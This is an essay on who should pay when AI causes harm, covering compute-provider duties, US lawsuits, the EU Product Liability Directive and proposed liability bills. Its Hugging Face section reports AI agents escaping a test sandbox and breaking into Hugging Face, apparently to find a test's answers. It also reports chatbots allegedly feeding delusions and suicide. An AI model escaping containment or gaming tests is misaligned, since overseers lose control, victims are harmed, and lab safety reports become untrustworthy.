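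Researchers have proposed building controls into chips so that regulators could detect large training runs. The idea needs more technical work, and it could drive buyers to rival chips without such controls. Still, adding them is probably the best change a liable chip maker could make. Like the gun and car makers in Hay and Spier's model, a chip maker can change its product's design even though it can't supervise the user. It could also sell only to data centres that check their customers. If chip makers took neither step, liability would mainly make chips more expensive.

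### Objections and replies

Computing is a general-purpose input, so restricting it affects good and bad uses alike. A cloud provider can be more selective than a chip maker because it can refuse a single customer, but it can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project by the electricity they use. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that measures at this level work best against harms that people can recognise without much context. A provider is suited to keeping a sanctioned group off its machines, but not to judging whether a chatbot's medical advice is safe.

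Closer monitoring would make the provider's decisions more precise, but it could expose trade secrets such as a lab's training methods. The provider may also be a competitor, as Google is to Anthropic. Heim and colleagues reply that providers can estimate the size and type of a job from information they mostly already have, and that they could report to the government only when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. This is a good defence of a rule that makes providers count chip-hours, but a weaker one of full liability, because a provider that might have to pay $90 billion would want to know much more than a job's size and type.

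A lab might also avoid detection by dividing a training run among several providers so that each sees only a small part. Heim and colleagues think this would be difficult at the frontier, where a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the reporting threshold were just above the amount of computing used to train current models, a lab would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Providers could also share information to catch such schemes, though competition law might limit what they can tell one another.

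Moving abroad is a more serious possibility. The largest cloud companies have their headquarters in the United States, so American rules apply widely, but strict rules would encourage other countries to build their own clouds. The United States and its allies could respond by selling advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar checks. That could hurt American chip companies, and it would work only while the allies kept their lead in chips.

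Upstream liability adds nothing when a developer has no outside provider. Google, for example, trains Gemini in its own data centres, so it would have to police itself. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies to itself, and suggest government inspections and protection for whistleblowers.

Efficiency gains are a harder problem. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, a large bill becomes a less reliable sign of danger. Restrictions may even speed this up. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that limits on chip exports may have pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to find more efficient methods. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but this would cover more and more harmless customers. It could also look for other warning signs, such as training data about biology, but providers can't currently see those without access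 to the customer's data.

Governments could abuse the power to cut companies off from computing, for example by targeting firms that the ruling party dislikes. Heim and colleagues recommend formal rules on who may use large-scale computing, along with a right of appeal. Liability could create a similar problem, because a provider that feared a ruinous judgment might drop any customer that looked risky, and the customer might have no way to appeal.

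### Whom experts hold responsible

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, so the experts answered the same questions in three rounds, from September to November 2025, and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

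The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only those they knew about. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures may be too high, because specialists often give higher odds of extreme events than people with a good forecasting record, and because those most worried about AI may have been more likely to take part.

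For each risk, the experts also rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing it, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models and governance bodies, such as governments and regulators, typically scored 4 or 5. Saeri and colleagues describe infrastructure providers' responsibility as "comparatively low", but also as moderate to high for many risks.

This is only weak evidence against upstream liability. The category of infrastructure providers included companies that supply data as well as those that supply computing. Each score also combined whether a group ought to act, whether it was able to, and how far it contributed to the harm, so a low score could mean that cloud companies can't help or that helping isn't their job. The study also didn't cover who should pay for the harm. Someone could consistently believe that developers should prevent accidents and that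 cloud companies should compensate victims when developers can't pay.

The experts also rated infrastructure providers the least vulnerable of the seven groups. If that rating is right, these companies have little to lose from most AI accidents, which is a reason to consider holding them liable.

### Specific duties instead of liability for outcomes

Heim and colleagues want governments to require providers to keep certain records, verify their largest customers, report suspected violations and refuse service when the law requires it. Airlines and banks already have similar duties. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse to board people in certain cases, and banks must look out for money laundering.

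A provider can carry out such duties with information it has or can reasonably obtain. If it were liable for outcomes, it would have to judge for itself which customers were likely to cause a disaster. A regulator is better placed to make that judgment if it can combine the provider's records with the developer's safety reports. The law can also limit what information the provider collects, whereas a provider that is liable for every accident has a reason to collect as much as it can.

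Duties are also easier to enforce before anything goes wrong. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the likelihood of punishment deters people far more than its severity. An inspector can find out this year whether a cloud company is checking its customers, but a lawsuit over a catastrophe may never come.

Specific duties could also prevent the perverse effect that Pitchford found when liable lenders raise their prices. If a provider owed damages only when it neglected its duties, it could avoid liability by fulfilling them and would not need to raise its prices to cover possible disasters.

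Making providers liable only when they break a specific duty would do more to prevent harm than to compensate victims. The main disadvantage is that victims would get nothing from a provider that had followed the rules, however rich it was. The rules might also be out of date or aimed at the wrong danger.

### Customer checks in US law

The United States has been trying to introduce identity checks for cloud customers since January 2021, when President Trump called for them in an executive order. President Biden's 2023 order added reports on foreign customers who train large AI models. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule based on both orders. The rule would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who were training AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict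 some foreign customers' access.

The rule has stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then. A year later, Curl and Rozenshtein still described the requirements as "in flux".

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power did not count as an export. This let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not legally import, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) announced the new rule as a way to close that gap.

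Companies now need a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to pass them on abroad, if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to certain foreign firms. The rule covers firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units on the government's scale of processing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement can also apply if a data centre starts serving such a firm after buying its chips. Data centres that were already serving these firms have 90 days to obtain a licence.

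To comply, data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their large customers. But the rule concerns where a customer comes from, not whether its models are safe. Neither this rule nor the stalled one requires cloud companies to check an American developer that trains a frontier model in the United States.

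## Would courts hold an upstream company liable today?

Under current American law, an upstream company can be liable for harm done by another company's AI system, but supplying computing power or money is not enough to make it liable. Victims usually have to show that the company helped design the dangerous product, knowingly helped the developer do wrong, or was careless itself. Legislators have proposed broader rules, but for now most injury claims rest on ordinary tort law.

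A plaintiff can win an early ruling and still lose the case. In American courts, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a claim before anyone has gathered evidence. The judge then assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim. Once both sides have gathered evidence, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, which ends the claim if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. A plaintiff who gets past both stages still has to win at trial.

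### What Google supplied to Character.AI

The leading case concerns Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

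In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounted Garcia's allegation that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character Technologies' app. According to Garcia, the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model, and wanted to release it to the public in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some of its employees warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words. But Garcia alleged that Google also encouraged the two engineers to keep developing the technology. They left that November to start Character Technologies.

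In May 2023, Google became the new company's cloud provider. It supplied the chips that ran the model and received a convertible note, a loan the lender can exchange for shares. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model. Google also rehired both founders.

According to the complaint, Google was the source of the technology, the compute provider and an investor. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app and that the app contained none of its proprietary technology. It also argued that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to helping it do wrong. In May 2025, the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including two based on Google's role as a supplier.

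### Google as the maker of a component

Product liability law covers companies that make parts of a product as well as the company that makes the whole. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, as when a weak brake cable snaps and causes a crash. It can also be liable for a sound component if it took a substantial part in building it into the product, and the combination was defective and caused the harm. For example, the maker of a strong cable could be liable if it helped to design brakes in which the cable was bound to jam.

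The judge said Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. The judge considered these allegations enough to support the claim that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The alleged defect was that the chatbots seemed so human that Sewell read too much into what they wrote.

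The component here is the model. The cloud service matters because it suggests that Google helped build the model into the app. An ordinary compute provider supplies no model, so a plaintiff would have to argue that the computing was itself a component. The plaintiff would then have to show that the computing was defective or that adding it made the product defective, which is hard if the chips worked as intended and the model was badly designed. The judge also cited a case in which the court held that designing car seats together with the carmaker did not by itself make a company a substantial participant in integrating the seats into the car.

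The ruling is more threatening to developers that license their models to other businesses. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on the decision, Goldman suggests that these developers might be strictly liable for harm caused by products built on their models. He fears that they would respond by keeping their models to themselves. The claim also depended on whether the app was a product, which was disputed. The judge held that it was, to the extent that the harm came from the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

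### Google as an accomplice

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else commit a wrong. A plaintiff has to prove that the main wrongdoer broke the law, that the defendant knew about it, and that the defendant gave substantial assistance.

The defendant must have actually known about the wrongdoing, and it is not enough that it should have known or ignored warning signs. Many of the cases behind this rule involve banks whose customers were running frauds. In one, a court let a claim against Wells Fargo proceed because the bank's fraud investigator had allegedly examined the customer's accounts and quickly concluded that something unusual was going on.

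Garcia could point to Google's research on LaMDA, which had identified dangers to users. The judge found that one could infer from this research that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. Goldman points out that the evidence might instead have shown that Google believed later changes to the model had dealt with the problem, in which case it lacked the necessary knowledge.

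Routine business services do not count as substantial assistance. The judge thought Google's service might be more than routine because the complaint alleged that only highly sophisticated customers could get it and that Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' needs. Garcia had also stressed how much Google helped, how long it did so and how close the two companies were.

Most compute providers know much less about a customer's model than Google allegedly knew about this one, and the actual-knowledge rule may encourage them to avoid learning more. Suppose a provider asks a lab for a safety audit, which finds that the lab's model helps users design pathogens. If the provider rents out its machines anyway, victims of a later attack can use the audit as evidence against it. A provider that never asked for an audit has a better defence. According to the economic models, upstream liability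 works best when providers check on their customers, but this rule can make checking legally risky.

### Does ordinary cloud service count as assistance?

NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade associations, filed a brief supporting Google's request for an immediate appeal. They relied on *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a 2023 US Supreme Court decision. The plaintiffs had sued social media companies over a terrorist attack by Islamic State (ISIS), alleging that the companies hosted and recommended the group's posts and did too little to remove them. The Court rejected the claim. It held that an aider and abettor must consciously and culpably take part in a wrongful act to help it succeed, and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the companies gave ISIS any special treatment.

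NetChoice and Chamber of Progress argue that Google gave Character Technologies no special treatment. In their account, the "customised" service consisted of tools that Character Technologies chose from Google's public catalogue and configured, as any business customer does. If supplying these tools counted as assistance, Microsoft and Oracle would face the same risk of liability for their cloud services, as would companies like Stripe, which processes payments for thousands of websites. None of them can review everything their customers do, so some might stop serving customers who looked risky.

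This is partly a dispute about facts. Garcia alleged that Google had tailored its service, and the judge had to assume that she was right. But the brief also raises the legal question of whether a supplier must intend to help the wrongdoer or only know about the wrong. The Florida judge asked about knowledge and assistance, while the brief would require intent as well.

*Taamneh* gives the strongest protection to a provider that sells a standard service to anyone with a credit card, and less to one with a close relationship to its customer, like Google's with Anthropic. The judgment-proof argument supports almost the reverse, because victims most need a richer defendant when the developer is a small start-up. Such a start-up is also the customer most likely to use a standard service from a provider that knows little about it.

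Garcia's allegations never went to trial. In January 2026, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). They also settled four similar cases. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit*, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how much Google agreed to pay, if anything. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Companies often settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so the settlement is weak evidence about whether Google would have lost.

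### How far does *Cox v. Sony* reach?

Two months later, the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), another case about a company whose customers broke the law. Cox was an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections that people had used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but according to Sony, it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

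All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Thomas wrote for seven of them that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seems to have rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a provider could be liable if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it.

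If the same rule governed injury claims, a compute provider would almost always win, because cloud computing has many harmless uses and providers do not encourage their customers to cause disasters. But the majority based its rule on the Copyright Act and earlier copyright cases. Most injury claims fall under state law, which state courts interpret, so those courts may find the reasoning in *Cox* persuasive but do not have to follow it. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement*, still expects lawyers to raise the case in disputes over AI systems that go wrong without anyone intending it.

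Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion, which Justice Jackson joined, is more useful for injury cases because it discusses the general law of aiding and abetting. She agreed that a defendant must intend to help the wrongdoer, but added that courts can sometimes infer intent if the defendant went ahead knowing that harm was certain or nearly certain. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone with it could be liable even if they did not want anyone to get hurt. Cox lacked that knowledge. It knew which connections people had used for piracy, but not who in a household or college dormitory was responsible.

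A cloud provider knows who its large customers are, so it could not use that defence as easily. But it could usually argue that it did not know harm was nearly certain. Even a provider that knew about the 2% chance of disaster in the earlier $100 billion example could argue this. The Florida judge's approach would be easier for victims, since the judge asked whether Google knew that the product was defective, not whether it knew that someone would die. The choice between the two approaches could decide many lawsuits over an AI catastrophe.

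Chip makers have a further defence. Justice Sotomayor also discussed *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, a 2025 case in which Mexico accused American gun makers of aiding illegal sales to drug cartels. The Supreme Court had little doubt that the gun makers knew about some illegal sales. But the companies sold to distributors they did not control, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers were supplying the cartels. Nvidia could make a similar argument if it sold chips to a cloud company that then rented them to a reckless lab.

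### Microsoft and the Adams case

A pending lawsuit against Microsoft could go further than *Garcia* did. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had spent months talking to ChatGPT, and the bank acting as executor of Adams' estate alleges that the chatbot fed his paranoid delusions and persuaded him that his mother was conspiring against him. The bank alleges defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and seeks punitive damages, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025).

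The defendants are OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft, and twenty unnamed OpenAI employees and investors. According to Fortune (2025), the main allegation against Microsoft is that it approved the 2024 release of a more dangerous version of ChatGPT while knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If that is true, Microsoft helped decide that the product was ready for the public, a much more direct role than lending money or renting out machines. It would also have known about the missing tests, which most suppliers would not.

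Shareholders are not normally liable for harm their company does. Courts can make an exception, called piercing the corporate veil, under strict conditions. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida said Florida law requires that the shareholder controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, and used it for fraud or another improper purpose that caused the injury. Other states' rules differ, but Amazon and Google would be unlikely to meet a test like this because their Anthropic shares carry no votes. An investor that approves a risky product is more exposed to liability, because plaintiffs can sue it for its own conduct.

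The case is still at an early stage. It has joined a group of lawsuits that one San Francisco judge is handling together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). In July 2026, the judge was only starting to plan how the litigation would proceed (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The group had about two dozen cases at that time, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

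Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge ruled in April 2026 that the state court case was not a reason to dismiss the federal one. The judge decided only whether the two cases could run side by side and did not rule on who was responsible for the deaths.

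An aiding-and-abetting claim against Microsoft has got further in a dispute that does not involve an injury. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit business, and accused Microsoft of helping it do so. In January 2026, a federal judge refused Microsoft's request for summary judgment on the claim against it, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) reports. The judge therefore thought the evidence was strong enough for a trial, which nobody established in *Garcia*. But proving that Microsoft knew about a corporate restructuring is very different from proving that it knew a chatbot was dangerous.

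### The Hugging Face break-in

The Adams case concerns a product on sale to the public, but an AI system can also cause harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks when AI agents, systems that can perform tasks with little human direction, escaped from the isolated environment meant to contain them. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

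Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted around two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that it has since strengthened its safeguards and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every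 major AI lab has identified.

California has sued only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, not Microsoft or any other supplier. The main allegations concern OpenAI's experiments and public statements, which a company that only rented out the machines would not have controlled.

California is also not seeking damages on behalf of the victims. It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that the public shares. It wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be much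 higher if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

Four advocacy groups had already filed a broader lawsuit that month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Google is named as a developer of frontier models, not as a cloud provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are not defendants. The groups want court orders rather than damages, so a supplier's ability to pay would add little to their case. Plaintiffs would have a much stronger reason to sue suppliers after an accident that left billions of dollars in losses uncompensated.

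### How contracts move the cost

Even if a court holds a cloud provider liable, the provider may not bear the final cost. Business contracts often contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to reimburse the other for certain losses. For example, an AI lab may promise to cover any claims that third parties bring against its cloud provider over the lab's use of the provider's computers.

An indemnity from the lab protects the provider only up to the amount the lab can pay. If victims win $500 million from the provider, a lab worth $10 billion can reimburse it in full, so the provider has little financial reason to worry about accidents of that size. But if the lab causes $100 billion of harm, and the provider has to pay the $90 billion that the lab cannot, the indemnity is worthless because the lab is already bankrupt. The provider could protect itself better by requiring the lab to buy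 insurance or set money aside in advance.

Cloud contracts also commonly cap what the provider owes its customer, often at the fees the customer paid over some recent period. Suppose a provider guards its data centre poorly, and a thief steals a lab's model and uses it to cause $5 billion of damage. The victims sue the lab and win. If the contract caps the provider's liability at $1 billion, the lab can recover at most that much from the provider, even though better security at the data centre would have been the cheapest way to prevent the theft. Such a cap weakens the provider's incentive to take precautions that no one else can.

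These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them, so the victims of the stolen model could still sue the provider for negligence and ask for the full $5 billion. They would have to persuade a court that the provider owed them a duty of care, and they might not succeed, because American courts are often reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's crimes. But they would be suing over the provider's own poor security, so they would not have to prove that it knew about any wrongdoing by the lab.

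Users are in a weaker legal position than strangers, because they usually accept a developer's terms of service, which may limit damages or require private arbitration instead of a court case. A catastrophe would injure many people who had never accepted any terms. An indemnity or liability cap in a contract between companies may determine which company pays them, but it can't take away their right to sue.

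### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to become clearer on whether software is a product. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the buyer's own device or in the cloud, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable if the software makes that product defective.

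Liability under the directive is strict, so victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it, provided the victim shows that it is likely. This could help people harmed by AI, because even experts find its inner workings hard to examine.

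Makers of defective components can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and a victim can collect the full amount from either. For example, if a company builds a medical app on a licensed model, the model is a component, and its developer could be liable if a defect in the model made the app dangerous. Component makers have a defence under the directive if the fault lay in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions.

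Components also include "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A standard example is live traffic data for a navigation system. The service must be connected to the product with the manufacturer's consent. The directive expressly excludes internet access, but it does not expressly exclude cloud hosting.

There is a good argument that hosting qualifies, because a chatbot that runs in a data centre cannot answer anyone if the data centre is down, and the developer chose to connect it. But a provider could argue that general-purpose computing is closer to internet access than to a traffic service made for a particular product. EU courts have not been able to settle this because the new rules do not yet apply.

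Even if hosting qualifies, the provider is liable only if its service was defective and made the product defective. A provider might have to pay if an outage stopped a medical device from warning a patient, or if poor security let an attacker tamper with the device's software. It would not have to pay just because a lab trained a dangerous model on machines that worked properly.

A cloud company could also become liable by selling other companies' models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's models through their clouds. If one of them brings an American model to the European market, it might count as the importer, depending on how the companies arrange the sale. Importers can be liable for defective products from outside the EU, so the cloud company could owe damages for a defect in the model even if its own machines worked properly.

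Contracts cannot limit what a company owes an injured person under the directive. The new rules also remove countries' option under the 1985 law to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for them. Hugging Face could not use the directive to recover its business losses from a break-in like the one in July. A hospital or power company whose systems an AI agent had shut down could not recover its losses this way either, although patients injured as a result might have a claim.

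## Whom would new AI liability laws make pay?

Since 2024, legislators have proposed many laws on who pays when AI causes harm. Almost all would make the developer pay, and some would make the deployer pay too. None would make a cloud provider, chip maker or investor pay for a disaster merely because it supplied the developer, although one draft could apply to cloud companies that sell access to other companies' models.

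Several of the best-known AI safety laws create reporting duties rather than liability. A reporting duty requires a company to disclose or check something, and the government can fine the company if it doesn't, even if nobody is harmed. Liability requires a company to compensate the people it has harmed. Some legislators have been willing to give compute providers reporting duties, but hardly any have tried to make them liable for what their customers' models do.

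### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage. The bill would not have given victims a new right to sue, but if a developer's violation led to death, injury or property damage, the state's attorney general could have sued for damages and a penalty. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation.

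The bill would also have made it harder for a rich technology company to protect itself by moving its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with too few assets to pay a judgment. If a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability unreasonably, courts could have held its affiliated companies jointly and severally liable.

Operators of large computing clusters would have had separate duties. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity, assess whether it planned to train such a model, keep records, and be able to shut down the customer's machines promptly. Fines for neglecting these duties would have been capped at $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations. The attorney general could also have sought damages for breaches of the bill, perhaps including breaches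 by operators. But an operator that had made the required checks would have owed nothing under the bill for a disaster its customer caused.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to the cluster rules, since they used the same measure of size.

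Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It dropped the cluster rules and the claim for damages. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must address the risk of catastrophes. While SB 53 was still a bill, Kiowa County Press described these as incidents contributing to 50 or more deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

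SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If a developer publishes a proper framework, follows it, files its reports and then causes $100 billion of harm, it owes nothing under SB 53. Its victims would have to rely on ordinary tort law, although the framework might help them show what precautions the developer had promised.

### A model bill for catastrophic harm

The most ambitious proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published it in July as a model state bill, which has no force unless a legislature passes it.

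The bill classes the development and release of frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for any catastrophic harm its model caused, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Harm is catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
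- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- more than $1 billion of property damage.

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over twelve months across all of a developer's models. A developer whose chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year could therefore be strictly liable, though each family might struggle to learn about the other 99. Victims of smaller accidents would still have to prove negligence or a defect. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly fall outside the bill.

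To count as a frontier developer, a company must have carried out a training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and must control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. A company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing would escape strict liability.

If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable. For example, one developer might train the model and another might make it better at cyberattacks. A developer that paid could recover part of the damages from the other, according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

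Another rule covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run or modify the model. The developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version within five years of release. If the start-up with $5 million downloaded a capable model and caused a disaster, the victims could sue the model's original developer instead, provided the harm passed one of the bill's thresholds. But the developer might be abroad and refuse to pay, or the harm might come after the five years, when the weights would still work.

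In either case, the victims could not use the bill to sue the start-up's cloud provider. The bill exempts companies that supply computing, hosting, networking or storage, along with deployers, distributors, universities and users. It also exempts investors and lenders that do not manage the developer's AI work day to day. So Amazon would owe nothing under the bill for renting machines to Anthropic or for owning part of the company.

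A cloud provider keeps this exemption only if it does not "direct or materially shape" the model's design, training, evaluation or release. This condition may matter most for Google, which develops frontier models and also provides compute. If Google helped design a customer's model, victims could argue that it was one of the developers responsible for the model.

Including evaluation in that condition could also discourage providers from requiring safety tests. Suppose Google refused to rent a large cluster to a lab until the lab had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons. If the model later caused a disaster, victims could argue that Google had shaped the model's evaluation and should lose its exemption. Google might decide it was safer not to ask for the test. The actual-knowledge rule for aiding and abetting creates a similar problem, but legislators could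 avoid it here by stating that a provider may set safety conditions without losing its exemption.

### Are the drafters' reasons convincing?

One reason for the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), is that victims cannot prove negligence when only the lab has access to the evidence. This is a good argument for strict liability, because a court would no longer need to decide which precautions the lab should have taken. But victims would still have to prove that a particular model caused the harm, which could be just as hard.

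The institute also argues that frontier AI, like blasting, remains dangerous even when its developers are careful. Porcaro (2026) makes the same comparison in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, but his version of strict liability could extend further up the supply chain. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, suggests that it might make a hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable. Victims could then sue a richer defendant, though Porcaro does not discuss how the host could have prevented the harm. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved this kind of liability for activities that threaten physical harm, so it may not cover stolen data or financial losses.

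The institute defends the exemptions by arguing that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. That is true of many start-ups, but Amazon and Microsoft are large enough to resist such contracts. The better argument for exempting them is that they usually cannot see what is wrong with a customer's model, so they are rarely the least-cost avoider.

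Neither argument addresses developers that cannot pay. According to the bill's findings, no single victim, deployer or downstream provider can absorb or insure against harm on this scale. But the bill does not require developers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of capital, so they may not be able to absorb the harm either.

For some developers, strict liability might even be a weaker incentive than negligence. In the earlier $100 billion example, a lab with $20 billion would take the $300 million precaution under negligence but skip it under strict liability.

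But if victims could never prove carelessness, a negligence rule would give the lab no reason to be careful, while strict liability would still make it willing to spend up to $200 million. So the case for the bill depends on how much victims can find out about a lab's conduct.

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse. He points out that society relies on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and he wants the government or neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate those risks in advance. A developer facing only negligence claims might prefer not to look for dangers that a plaintiff could later accuse it of ignoring. Strict liability reduces that temptation, because the developer would have to pay whether or not it had known of the danger.

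### The cloud as a distributor

The Future of Life Institute published a second template at the same time, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would class frontier models as products, which would settle the dispute over whether product liability covers them. It treats some cloud companies very differently than the strict liability bill does.

| | Strict liability bill | Product liability bill |
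|---|---|---|
| What victims must prove | The model caused catastrophic harm | The model was defective and caused harm, however small |
| Who could have to pay in full | Frontier developers that contributed to the model | Frontier developers, distributors and deployers |
| Cloud company that only rents out machines | Exempt if it did not shape the model | Unclear |
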